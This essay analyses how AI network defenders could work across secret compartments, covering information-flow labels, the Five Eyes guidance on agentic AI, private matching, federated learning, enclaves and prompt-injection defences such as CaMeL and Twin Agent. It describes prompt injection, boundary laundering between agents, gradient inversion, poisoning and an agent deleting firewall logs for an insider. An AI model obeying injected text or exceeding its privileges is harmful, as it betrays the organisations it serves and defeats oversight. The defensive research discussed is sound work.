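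Denning's model misses this because she assumed that the label of a result depends only on the labels of its inputs, whatever the program does with those inputs. She noted that designers could add special processes to represent exceptions, but pooled logs could produce far too many to list. Ten thousand records make about 50 million pairs, and no official could check what each pair reveals, let alone each group of three.

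An AI defender makes the problem worse because it looks for associations, and those that expose an intruder often come from the same records as those that expose a program. A pool of logs from many programs may therefore need a stricter label than any of those programs. Sandhu says that information about the state of a whole system can go only in files with the "system-high" label, which covers everything on that system. He adds that sometimes nobody has system-high clearance on highly sensitive systems. A network-wide defender on such a system could therefore write reports that nobody was cleared to read.

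An intruder who is already inside could compile the same records, but would have to gather them program by program without attracting attention. The defender's store would hold them all in one place, already sorted. The compilation argument is therefore strongest against a permanent central store and weaker against a defender that reads a few records where they are and keeps no copy.

### Secrets in a model's weights

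Deleting copied logs doesn't help if the model has learned from them. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers. If developers train a model on documents from Programs A and B, some of the contents can end up in the weights, and a user who asks the right questions may be able to extract them. Nobody can identify which weights contain Program B's secrets and lock them when someone from Program A logs in. In Denning's model, the weights are a result computed from all the training data, so they carry the label {A, B}, and so does every answer the model gives, even one unrelated to either program. The only sure way to remove Program B's data is to train the model again without it.

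The alternative is to train the model without any secret documents and supply them only at the time of use. When an analyst asks a question, separate software searches a library the analyst is cleared to read and gives the relevant documents to the model, which answers from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. German (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *These startups are racing to make AI safe* that several companies build such systems for US defence and intelligence agencies. The systems often erase questions and answers at the end of each session.

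Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gave German an example. An analyst who covers Iraq should not read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. If the agency trained a model on all its files, the analyst could ask it for those sources' real names. With retrieval, the analyst's library contains no documents about China, so the model has no names to reveal. Raymond now runs Unstructured, a company that prepares documents for such libraries, so he has a commercial interest in the distinction. But the label rules support his point, because the label on a retrieval session depends only on the documents in that session.

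German also quotes Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, who studies defence technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. She called the choice "kind of a Catch-22". "Feed it enough, it knows too much," she said, but a model given too little can't do its job. Harding was speaking about AI assistants for confidential files in general, not about network defence.

Retrieval resolves the Catch-22 for the Iraq analyst, who needs only one library, but not for a network defender. To detect the theft in the earlier example, the defender must view records from several programs together, and that session then carries all of their labels. Retrieval still helps because the combined label need not outlast the session if the defender saves no notes.

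Detectors that produce no text can also reveal secrets. Suppose developers train one detector on both programs' logins so that it learns what is normal. An analyst in Program A who suspects that a hidden server exists could enter a made-up login to that server and see how unusual the detector rates it. If the detector rates the login as routine, the server probably exists. Pooled baselines help protect small programs, but they could also expose those programs to this kind of probing.

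Developers who want the benefits of training could build a separate model for each label. They would need far fewer models than there are possible labels, because most labels go unused. Sandhu describes a lattice based on common military practice in which four levels and eight compartments allowed 1,024 labels, of which only 21 were in use. Training 21 models may well be affordable, although the ones for small programs would have little data to learn from.

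### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026 cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) gave this position official support. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which they wrote jointly, recommends never granting AI agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The US National Security Agency co-wrote the paper, which is meant for governments as well as companies, but it doesn't discuss compartments or special access programs.

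Their main example is an invented agent that handles purchasing. To save trouble, an organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its decisions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges through it. The attacker can now change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

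The agencies call this a "confused deputy", trusted software that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. A defender with access to many programs could become one through a compromised log-search tool. An attacker might not need to break into anything. Researchers have shown that AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in data the model reads, such as a file name or a log entry, so that the model treats it as an instruction.

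Another scenario in the guidance is closer to network defence. An organisation lets an agent install security patches and gives it permission to write almost anywhere. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT staff asks it to apply a patch to every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the logs and destroying the evidence in them. Least privilege would have prevented the damage, since installing patches doesn't require permission to delete firewall logs.

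Supporters of AI defence can reply that the agencies' advice, taken literally, rules out most of an agent's useful work. The logs of a classified network are sensitive by definition, and isolating a machine during a weapons test is not low-risk. An agent that followed the advice could do little more than summarise published threat reports.

Much of the guidance doesn't fit such a strict reading, because its precautions would be pointless if agents only ever did harmless work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to deploy agents in phases, with "progressively increasing access and autonomy". They want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. They also advise giving agents credentials for privileged actions only when they need them, and requiring both agreement among several agents and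 a person's approval for high-stakes actions.

Other passages support the literal reading. The agencies want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. They also advise organisations to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency until security practices and standards mature. On this reading, an agent starts with low-risk work, and each extension of that work depends on how it has performed so far.

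The advice against broad access is firmer. The phased approach lets access grow, but the agencies still want each agent to have only the minimum its task requires, and they recommend separating high-risk agents into distinct domains. A defender that works only in Program A and asks a person before isolating a machine could eventually meet these conditions, but a single agent that reads and acts across every program almost certainly could not. The Australian agency's red-team scenario, published the same month, is hard to reconcile with this advice.

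The agencies also suggest dividing the work among agents with separate roles, such as an "Orchestrator", a "Reader" and an "Actuator", and denying agents write access to logs. On a classified network, a Reader labelled {A, B} could search both programs' records but not change anything, while an Actuator labelled {A} could isolate Program A's machines without seeing Program B's data. An intruder who took over the Reader could steal records but not shut anything down. Taking over the Actuator would let the intruder disrupt Program A but learn nothing directly about Program B. Any message from the Reader to the Actuator would still be a write from {A, B} into {A}, so officials would have to decide what it may contain.

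## The case for sharing alerts while keeping data separate

Both arguments so far rest on the assumption that a defender must read raw logs from several programs to find an intruder who moves between them. Some designs keep the logs inside each program, or encrypt them before they leave, and share only a short result. If that result can expose the intruder without exposing the program's secrets, governments don't have to choose between isolated defenders and a single defender that can read every program's logs.

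| Design | What moves | Who can read it | What an intruder gains by taking over the centre | What still fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local defenders with a central analyst | Short alerts in a fixed format | The analyst, and the guard that checks the alerts | All the alerts, and a way to send false orders | Attacks that no local defender reports |
| Private matching | Scrambled versions of addresses or file fingerprints | Nobody, unless enough programs hold the same item | A record of which programs share an item | Attackers who use a new address for each program |
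| Federated learning | Changes to a shared detection model | The server that combines them | Updates that may reveal the logs behind them | Sites that send harmful updates |
| Protected enclave | Encrypted raw logs | Approved software in a sealed part of a processor | All the logs, if the seal fails | Errors in the approved software |

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from university experiments and unclassified networks.

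### Local defenders with a central analyst

In the first design, each program runs its own AI defender, which can read only that program's data. When the defender finds something odd, it fills in a form with the time to the nearest ten minutes, a type of event from an agreed list, any shared server involved, and a confidence level from one to four. A guard checks that each field holds a permitted value and passes the form to a central analyst, either a person or another AI model. The form has no space for a file name or a sentence, so the defender can't reveal a codeword by accident or pass on an attacker's written instructions.

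Under the label rules, alerts can move up to an analyst whose label covers every program. The analyst's replies are harder to allow safely, because a message to Program B may reveal something about Program A. Limiting replies to a fixed list can reduce the leak. If the list has 16 messages, each one carries at most four bits of information. If the guard allows ten a day, a hostile analyst could leak 40 bits a day through the choice of messages, or about 1.8 kilobytes a year. Leaking documents at that rate would be very slow, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a week. The guard would also have to send messages at set times, since their timing can carry information.

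An intruder who took over the analyst would learn that Program A had a suspicious login at about 23:40, but not whose account it was or what the program does. Taking over one local defender would expose only its own program's logs.

### Private matching

Suppose the same outside machine contacts three programs. The contact wouldn't seem unusual to any one program's defenders, and no team wants to show the others its full list of visitors. The teams could identify the machine using private set intersection, a family of cryptographic methods for finding the items that several lists share without revealing the rest.

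Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum (2025), in *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection*, built a version that reveals an address only if at least a chosen number of participants have seen it. With a threshold of three, each participant uses a shared secret key to turn every address *s* on its list into a curve:

P(x) = c₁x + c₂x²

The key and the address determine c₁ and c₂, so the same address gives every participant the same curve. Each participant sends a central computer (the aggregator) one point from each of its curves. Three points are enough to reconstruct such a curve, and every genuine curve equals zero at x = 0. Two points reveal nothing about whether participants share an address, so the aggregator tries points in threes. If a reconstructed curve equals zero at x = 0, three participants almost certainly hold the same address.

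The team tested the method on a week of connection logs from 54 Canadian research and educational institutions. Their network provider, CANARIE, collects about eight billion log records a day. For each hour's data, the aggregator took an average of 170 seconds, and at most 438, to find the matches among about 33 institutions. The previous best method would have taken days. CANARIE's members currently send it their logs in readable form, so private matching could replace an existing central store.

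The aggregator learns which participants reported the same address, but not the address itself. This is harmless for universities, but if the participants are unacknowledged programs, even the fact that three of them had the same visitor may be secret.

The guarantee also depends on honest participants. Arpaci and colleagues acknowledge that someone could add a made-up entry to find out whether others hold it. In the faster version of the method, an aggregator that obtained the shared key from one participant could test every possible address, and IPv4, the older type of internet address, has only about 4.3 billion values. A slower version divides the key among several holders and stays secure if at least one of them refuses to collude with the aggregator.

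Private matching would miss the theft described earlier, because the contractor's address appears only in Program B's records, and the update server's address appears in all three programs' records every week, so a match on it would not stand out. The Canadian method works because an outside machine seldom has a good reason to contact the internal machines of several institutions, but shared servers on a classified network routinely contact many programs. The programs would do better to match fingerprints of unfamiliar software, which would reveal an intruder who installed the same tool in three places.

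### Federated learning

Federated learning lets sites train one detector without pooling their logs. A server sends each site a copy of the detector, and the site trains it on local records and sends back only the resulting changes to the weights. The server averages these changes and sends out the updated detector. A program of 30 people could then use a detector that has also learned about normal behaviour from larger programs' records, although this does not establish how accurate such detectors are.

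The updates can also reveal which sites face the same attacker. Röder, Babu and Schleif (2026), in *Federated Attack Campaign Detection via Contrastive Encoding of Threat Indicators*, divided recorded traffic among ten simulated sites so that none saw the whole of any attack campaign. Each site gave its model extra training on traffic from known malicious addresses, and the server grouped sites whose updates changed the model in similar ways. The server recovered groups of sites facing the same campaign without receiving any addresses. But the researchers found that this worked mainly because the sites' data already differed. Ordinary updates therefore already reveal something about who is under attack. The paper leaves the design of a better encoding as an open problem.

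Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, reconstructed exact training records from a single model update. Suppose a site trains on two records, (2, 40) and (23, 5), each giving an hour and the number of megabytes sent. Each neuron in the model's first layer activates on some records but not others. For each neuron, the update contains the sum of the records that activated it, each times a multiplier, and separately the sum of those multipliers.

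- Only the first record activates neuron 1, with a multiplier of 0.2. The update contains (0.4, 8) and 0.2, and dividing one by the other gives (2, 40), the exact record.
- Both records activate neuron 2, with multipliers of 0.1 and 0.3. The update contains (7.1, 5.5) and 0.4, which reveals neither record directly.
- The attacker now knows the first record, calculates its share of neuron 2's total, and subtracts it. That leaves (6.9, 1.5) and 0.3, and dividing again gives (23, 5).

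Earlier attacks of this type stopped after the first step. By repeating the subtraction, an observer who only read the updates recovered 94 to 100 percent of the images in batches of up to 128. The observer also recovered a complete batch of 64 rows from a data table, which is closer to a log file than images are. The attack works only if the model has a common type of first layer and the update is computed from a single batch. It would not apply directly to the experiment by Röder and colleagues, because sites worked through all their batches before sending anything. However, their system has no defence of its own against reconstruction.

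Encryption can help keep each site's data private. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026) describes an intrusion detection system whose server combines encrypted updates without reading them. When its developers tried to reconstruct the training data, the result scored 0.07 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. But the server also can't compare individual updates to find a shared campaign, so the sites have to choose between this protection and campaign detection.

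An intruder who controls one site can also poison the model by sending updates that train it to treat the intruder's traffic as normal. Every other site then receives the poisoned model, and encryption makes the harmful update harder to spot. Federated learning doesn't solve the label problem either, because the shared weights still derive from every program's secrets.

### Protected enclaves

An enclave is a part of a processor that keeps its data encrypted in memory, so the machine's administrators and operating system can't read it. Before sending any logs, each program requests a signed fingerprint of the software inside the enclave and checks it against the version its officials approved, a process called attestation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar check that would require AI agents to prove they are running unmodified code.

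This design comes closest of the four to the network-wide defender. Software in the enclave could read all four logs of the theft, follow the intruder through the update server, and release a single alert without anyone needing to read the combined records.

But the raw logs do leave their programs, so a hardware flaw could expose all of them at once. In 2018, for example, researchers published Foreshadow, an attack that extracted data from Intel's enclaves. Attestation also proves only which software is running, and an approved, unmodified AI model can still follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a log. Officials also still have to decide what information each program may receive from the enclave.

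### Limits on action

Separating data does little good if a local defender has unlimited power over its own program. In the purchasing example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker who compromised a minor tool gained all the privileges of the agent that used it.

The agencies' remedy starts with giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, so the agent that reads logs can't pass itself off as the one that changes systems. The acting agent has no standing privileges. Instead, an access service issues it a credential for each task, which expires when the task is done. For example, a credential might let the agent block one address on one firewall for the next ten minutes, so an intruder who stole it an hour later couldn't use it. The agencies also want signed commands, a fresh check before each privileged request, and a ban on agents changing their own privileges.

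The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval, because an agent that classified its own actions could avoid the check. For example, a person must review any request to delete logs before the agent can proceed. On a classified network, sending a message from one compartment to another should also need approval, because an undo function like Project Griffin's can't reverse the disclosure of a secret.

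The US military may struggle to issue and withdraw credentials this quickly. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency is still looking for a company to build a prototype of its next identity system. The current system has fragmented directories, workflows that cause problems with the separation of roles, and an add-on that causes "severe latency" when connecting users across the services. The agency has until September 2027 to provide a department-wide system, but only for networks up to the Secret level, so a Top Secret special access program would need its own arrangements.

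### Keeping attackers' text away from decisions

Fixed-format alerts stop an attacker's words from leaving a program, but the local defender still has to read those words, which may include prompt injections. One solution is to split the defender so that the part that reads the attacker's text can't choose what to do.

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a well-known version, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model reads the data but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program. It tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, and checks the tags against a security policy before each action.

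Suppose an analyst asks the defender to find the workstation that the engineer's account used on Monday night, and to isolate it if the account had never used it before. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the login records, has the quarantined model extract the workstation's name, and isolates that machine if the name isn't on the account's usual list. An instruction in a log entry to delete the firewall logs has no effect, because the program has no deletion step. But the entry might still cause the quarantined model to extract the wrong name, and then the defender would isolate the wrong machine. Only the policy can prevent that, for instance by protecting certain servers from isolation.

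This protection can have serious drawbacks. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) compared CaMeL with an undefended agent on AgentDojo, a set of everyday tasks, such as handling email and making payments, with attacks hidden in the data. They also tested their own successor to CaMeL on AgentDojo and on software repairs.

| Tasks and model | Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
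|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Software repairs, GPT-5.2 | None | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Software repairs, GPT-5.2 | Complete separation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Software repairs, GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |

To save money, the team let CaMeL retry a failed plan fewer times than its developers had, which lowered its score from about 35 percent. *SecureClaw* (2026) similarly reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL keeps "comparable task performance".

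How much CaMeL lowers task completion depends heavily on the model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with five models on industrial maintenance tasks. The completion rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so the drop may continue to shrink as models improve.

CaMeL's policy checks matter as well. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL when the checks were off. Turning them on stopped every attack, but task completion fell sharply. With the checks off, CaMeL also failed when a user asked it to follow the instructions in a file, because the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said, including an attacker's instructions. A network defender could make the same mistake with a list of emergency procedures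 that an intruder had edited.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most task failures occurred because CaMeL commits to a plan before seeing the data. This is a serious weakness in an investigation, where each discovery determines the next question.

Twin Agent works without the fixed plan. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted text but can't act. At each step, it may send a short hint to a Safe Agent, which can act but never sees that text. Hints were limited to 100 characters in the software-repair tests, and a detector blocks any that look like attacks. The idea is that a short hint can help a strong model with its next step but isn't long enough to take the model over. Longer hints led to more completed tasks but also more successful attacks.

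The system is harder to defend when the attacker knows how it works. When Hu and colleagues wrote attacks specifically for it, the Explore Agent copied the malicious hint every time. The detector missed at least one hint in 57 of 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11, or 4.7 percent of all tasks. None of those 11 attacks succeeded again when repeated five times, so luck played a part. But an intruder can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 62 percent of the time.

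The hint limit also leaves room for leaks. It makes it harder to send in an order, but a codeword and a test date fit easily within 100 characters. Twin Agent could therefore help a defender inside one compartment, but messages between compartments would still need to come from a fixed list.

Connecting several protected agents creates another weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An attacker had placed an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents correctly treated it as data, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the entire request as trusted, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering. A central analyst who wrote to local defenders in ordinary sentences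 could pass on an attacker's instructions in the same way.

Their solution sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, and the model that plans the receiving agent's actions never reads the data. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with separate CaMeL agents, and never with the new version, which lowered the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points. Its security proof covers agents arranged in a hierarchy, like local defenders under one analyst, but not agents that message each other freely or share a store of notes. The software can also miss when a value depends on a branch the program didn't take, the kind of implicit flow that Denning described in 1976.

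### One alert from Program A to Program B

The earlier theft example shows how these parts could work together. The update server belongs to no single program and has its own defender.

1. **Monday, 23:40.** Program A's defender sees the engineer's account log in from an unfamiliar workstation. Twelve minutes later the account connects to the update server. The defender sends an alert with three facts: unfamiliar workstation, update server, low confidence. The engineer's name stays in Program A.
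2. **Monday, 23:58.** The update server's defender sees an account open the file that holds the server's password. It reports a password file opened, with medium confidence.
3. **Tuesday, 00:10.** The central analyst notices that both alerts involve the same server and chooses a reply from the approved list: "Hold changes made by the update server." The guard sends it to every program that uses the server, so the message doesn't reveal where the trouble began.
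4. **Wednesday, 02:10.** The server's account tries to add an address to the list that Program B's contractor link may reach. Program B's defender would normally allow this. Now it holds the change and wakes the program's duty officer.
5. **Wednesday, 02:25.** The officer rejects the change and approves a block on the address. The access service issues a credential that allows only this block and expires in ten minutes. A separate acting agent applies it, and Program B sends back one word: "contained".

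The intruder can no longer send files to the contractor's plant. The analyst never learns that Program B has a contractor, and Program B never learns whose password the intruder stole. Every program learns that the update server is under suspicion, but officials accepted that disclosure when they approved the list.

### Lost evidence, false orders and the combined picture

The example works because two defenders reported weak evidence, which their operators might easily have set them up not to do. If maintenance software opens the password file 50 times a day, the update server's defender will learn to ignore it, and the analyst will have only a low-confidence login alert. A local defender has to decide what matters without knowing what has happened elsewhere, so its summary is most likely to leave out the evidence of a rare attack. Arpaci and colleagues cite earlier research in which pooled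 raw logs revealed attacks that individual institutions would have missed.

Lower thresholds would help a little. If three programs and the update server each reported 300 mildly odd events a week, the analyst would receive about 170 a day, which software could easily handle. But the evidence that connects two events is often in an ordinary log entry. The analyst would need to ask follow-up questions, such as whether any account opened a password file in the 20 minutes after a particular login. Local defenders could answer yes or no without releasing the log. However, each question would reveal something about the investigation to the program that receives it, and a long series of answers could reveal much of the log.

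Every message passes through the guard, which makes it an obvious target. A guard that checks only a few fixed fields can be small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly, unlike a language model that judges free text. But even a perfect guard can't verify that the information in a correctly filled-in form is true. An intruder who controlled Program A's defender could falsely report an attack on the update server and stop every program from installing security patches. The analyst would then be a confused deputy, a trusted party tricked into misusing its authority. Programs could reduce this risk by requiring evidence from a second source and setting an expiry time on every hold. However, the first precaution would also help a real intruder who left only one trace, and the second would help one who was willing to wait.

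Finally, someone still has to hold the combined information. Private matching reveals to the aggregator which programs share a visitor, and the campaign-detection experiment reveals to the server which sites face the same attacker. The central analyst gradually builds a history of which programs use which shared servers and when they have trouble, and that history could be more sensitive than any single alert. It still reveals far less than the raw logs would, and the analyst could delete old alerts on a schedule, though this would mean missing slow attacks.

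The Department of Defense already trusts its central special access program office and the holders of a few posts with information of this kind. An analyst's team could work under the same authority. The team would need enough people to keep someone on duty at all hours, so the department might have to add to a list of posts that it tries to keep short.

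## How much detection is lost when defences are divided

The case for a network-wide defender depends on whether it would catch attacks that defenders who each see only one part of the network would miss. The earlier example of a theft across three programs makes this plausible, but it is invented, so it can't show how often this happens. The public evidence, almost all of it from unclassified networks, suggests that a divided defence can work well or very badly, depending on which records it gives up.

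### The 2023 theft of officials' email

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese government read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The mailboxes were on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The best account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government set up to investigate serious incidents.

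The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, which are pieces of data that prove to a mail server that a user has already logged in. The server accepts a token if its signature is valid, so the hackers could use the key to make tokens for other people's accounts. The key should have worked only for consumer email, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business and government mailboxes too. When the board finished its work, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

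The State Department noticed first. On June 15 its security team saw anomalies in access to its mail, and the next day the team's own detection rule, "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule analysed a log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. By then the hackers had been reading mail for at least a month. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

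This is strong evidence for keeping detailed logs. Customers without the premium service couldn't have written the same rule, and the board recommended that cloud companies include a minimum standard of audit logging at no extra charge. The case is weaker evidence for pooling logs, because the State Department raised the alarm using only its own logs.

Microsoft's wider view then helped it identify 21 more affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The board found that only Microsoft could have identified most of the victims. Microsoft told the Commerce Department that it was a victim on June 23, eight days after the State Department first saw signs of the intrusion. If each department had been able to see only its own mail and had nobody to report to, the others might never have found out.

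But Microsoft had the wide view from the start and still failed to detect the theft. Its identity system had not issued the forged tokens, so comparing the tokens in use with the tokens issued could in principle have exposed them. Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or taken over someone's device, and it discovered the forged tokens only on June 26, ten days after the State Department's call. The case therefore supports having someone who can trace an attack across organisations once one of them reports it, but it doesn't show that such a person, or an AI model in the same position, would have noticed the attack before it was reported.

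### Local, federated and central detectors on the same data

Researchers can measure the loss more directly by training different detectors on the same traffic. *Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection* (Azad and Atkison, 2026) uses CICIDS2017, a public dataset of five days of network traffic with ordinary activity and 14 types of attack. Azad and Atkison divided about 2.5 million records among six simulated sites so that each site had many examples of some attacks and few of others.

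The central detector trained on pooled records, and each local detector trained only on its own site's records. The plain federated detector was one model shared by all the sites. In the personalised version, each site then trained that model further on its own records. The table gives the share of records each detector classified correctly, calculated for each category and then averaged so that a rare attack counts as much as a common one.

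| Detector | Own site's traffic, 4 categories | Network-wide traffic, 4 categories | Own site's traffic, 8 categories | Network-wide traffic, 8 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 93.3% | 85.0% | 78.6% | 65.1% |
| Plain federated | 86.2% | 84.7% | 69.1% | 64.8% |
| Personalised federated | 94.0% | 79.4% | 82.1% | 59.1% |
| Local only | 92.9% | 70.5% | 82.6% | 54.0% |

The local detectors roughly matched the central one on their own sites' traffic with four broad categories and beat it with eight narrower ones. On traffic from the whole network, they fell behind by 14 percentage points with four categories and 11 with eight. The gap for attacks alone is probably wider, because ordinary traffic is one of the categories and is easy to recognise. Plain federated training closed almost all of the network-wide gap without pooling any logs, but it made the detector worse at recognising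 each site's own traffic.

The local detectors were weak because they had seen few examples of other sites' attacks. This would matter if an intruder used one method against Program A in March and the same method against Program B in April. But the detectors classified each record separately, and none had to connect a login in one program with a file transfer in another. The comparison therefore measures how well sites can learn from each other's past attacks, but provides little evidence of how well they can follow one intruder between them.

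Azad and Atkison give false-alarm rates only for the personalised design. With four categories, it labelled 0.7 percent of ordinary records as attacks and missed 2.5 percent of attacks on its own sites' traffic.

Other experiments compare false alarms more directly, with mixed results. In *Federated Intrusion Detection System Based on Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2025), a central detector found 95 percent of the attacks in one dataset, but about a third of its alerts were false. The federated versions raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. On another dataset, CICIDS2017, they found at least as many attacks as the central detector. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on CAN Intrusion Detection* (2025) tested a detector for the internal networks of cars, with the training data spread over 50 vehicles. The federated version detected fewer attacks than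 the central one but had a lower median false-alarm rate.

How researchers prepare the data can matter more than whether they pool it. *Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System* (2025) counted the pairs of attack types in which a detector trained on the first could also recognise the second. The central detector, trained on pooled data, did this for 13 pairs, while the federated detector, trained without pooling, did it for only 5. When the researchers resampled each site's data to make up for the shortage of some attacks, the federated detector's count rose to 22.

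### Connections that cross a boundary

*Entente* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem closer to that of an intruder who moves between programs. Its detectors treat a network as a graph, with machines as points and connections as lines between them, and look for connections that don't fit the usual pattern. One of its datasets, OpTC, comes from a US military research program that simulated attacks on a network. Xu, Li and colleagues divided that network's 814 machines into three sites.

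The researchers measured average precision, which approaches 1 when a detector ranks nearly all the malicious connections above the innocent ones. The central detector scored 0.70, ordinary federated averaging scored 0.66, and their own federated method, Entente, scored 0.83. They suggest that information from distant machines can add noise to a central model. When they set Entente to catch about 90 percent of the malicious connections, roughly one alert in five was false.

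They then stripped each site's graph of the connections between its own machines and those at other sites. Entente's score fell from 0.83 to 0.01, and it ranked malicious connections slightly worse than random guessing would.

Another of their datasets helps explain the collapse. It comes from the internal network of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and includes simulated attacks. When the researchers divided that network into four sites, at least 492 of the 517 malicious connections, or 95 percent, crossed from one site to another, so a site that ignored such connections would have missed nearly the whole attack.

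This is less discouraging for supporters of compartments than it sounds, because a site can see these connections in its own logs. One end of each connection is on its own machines. In the theft example, Program C's records include the nightly transfers to the update server. A local defender could therefore keep much of its ability to detect intruders if it kept the records of traffic entering and leaving its program. But officials might want to remove these records, since a connection to an unfamiliar server can reveal an unacknowledged program. The experiment suggests that removing them could reduce detection far more than not pooling the other records.

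Records of cross-boundary traffic still capture only part of an attack. In the theft, only the update server's own log shows the intruder switching accounts, so even a careful search of Program B's and Program C's records would miss it. Xu and colleagues scored individual connections, so their results don't show how often a defender needs this kind of evidence to reconstruct an intruder's route.

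Xu and colleagues also compared Entente with separate local detectors at three sites in the Los Alamos data, and let each local detector keep its cross-boundary connections. Entente did better than the local and central detectors at all three sites. But none of the designs did well on this dataset, and the central detector's average precision across the whole network was only 0.009.

### Why test data can flatter a detector

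Attacks are far more common in many test datasets than on real networks. In Azad and Atkison's four-category test, about 17 percent of the records were attacks. At the error rates they report, the personalised detector would raise about one false alarm for every 29 attacks it caught. If only one record in 10,000 belonged to an attack, a million records would include 100 malicious ones. The same detector would catch about 98 of them and raise about 6,800 false alarms, or about 70 for each attack it caught.

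The Los Alamos data shows the same problem. Given one random malicious connection and one random innocent one, the central detector would rank the malicious one as more suspicious about 98 percent of the time. Its average precision is still low because innocent connections are so numerous that even a small fraction of them outnumbers the malicious ones.

The way researchers split data into training and test sets can also make detection easier. Azad and Atkison took each site's training and test records from the same recordings, so a detector could score well by recognising the particular attacks it had trained on. An intruder with a new method would be harder to catch, whether the detector was local, federated or central.

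The boundaries between sites are artificial too. Azad and Atkison assigned attacks to sites by type. Xu and colleagues didn't know where the machines in their data were, so they grouped them with a clustering algorithm. If such an algorithm groups machines that often communicate, connections between groups will be unusual, and an attacker who crosses a boundary will stand out. Secret programs that share an update server would have many legitimate connections across their boundaries, so Entente might do worse there. But some errors in the Los Alamos data probably make detectors look worse than they are. For example, the supposedly attack-free training period may contain attacks.

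### AI agents with some of the logs missing

Unlike these detectors, an AI agent chooses which records to look up. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents investigate the same attacks with full and partial logs. The researchers reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports and hid them in 16.4 million synthetic log records, of which fewer than 0.07 percent belonged to the attacks. Their main tests used ten of these attacks and eleven language models. Each agent received three leads, only one of them from the attack, then searched the logs and wrote a report citing individual records.

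For each step of an attack, the researchers specified which combinations of records would prove that it happened. This let them distinguish between what the logs could prove and what the agent found. The table includes results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which found the most evidence with full logs.

| Logs available | Attack steps that the logs could prove | Share of provable steps for which GPT-6 Astra found the evidence |
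|---|---|---|
| All | 97.3% | 80.3% |
| Endpoint records only | 85.3% | 79.5% |
| Network records only | 37.3% | 77.8% |
| All types, with older records deleted | 65.3% | 62.2% |
| All types, with some records sampled out | 94.7% | 74.2% |

The attacks behind the last column differ somewhat from row to row, so small differences there mean little. The middle column is more informative. An agent with only network records could not have proved most of what the intruder did, however capable it was, while an agent with only endpoint records could still have proved most of it. Deleting older records also reduced what an agent could prove by more than removing all the network records did. A program might therefore gain more by keeping its logs for longer than by opening its network records to a central defender.

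Most agents used far less evidence than they had. On average, the eleven models found enough records to prove 44.3 percent of the provable steps, but cited enough in their reports to prove only 25 percent. Wider access would often have given these models more records that they didn't use.

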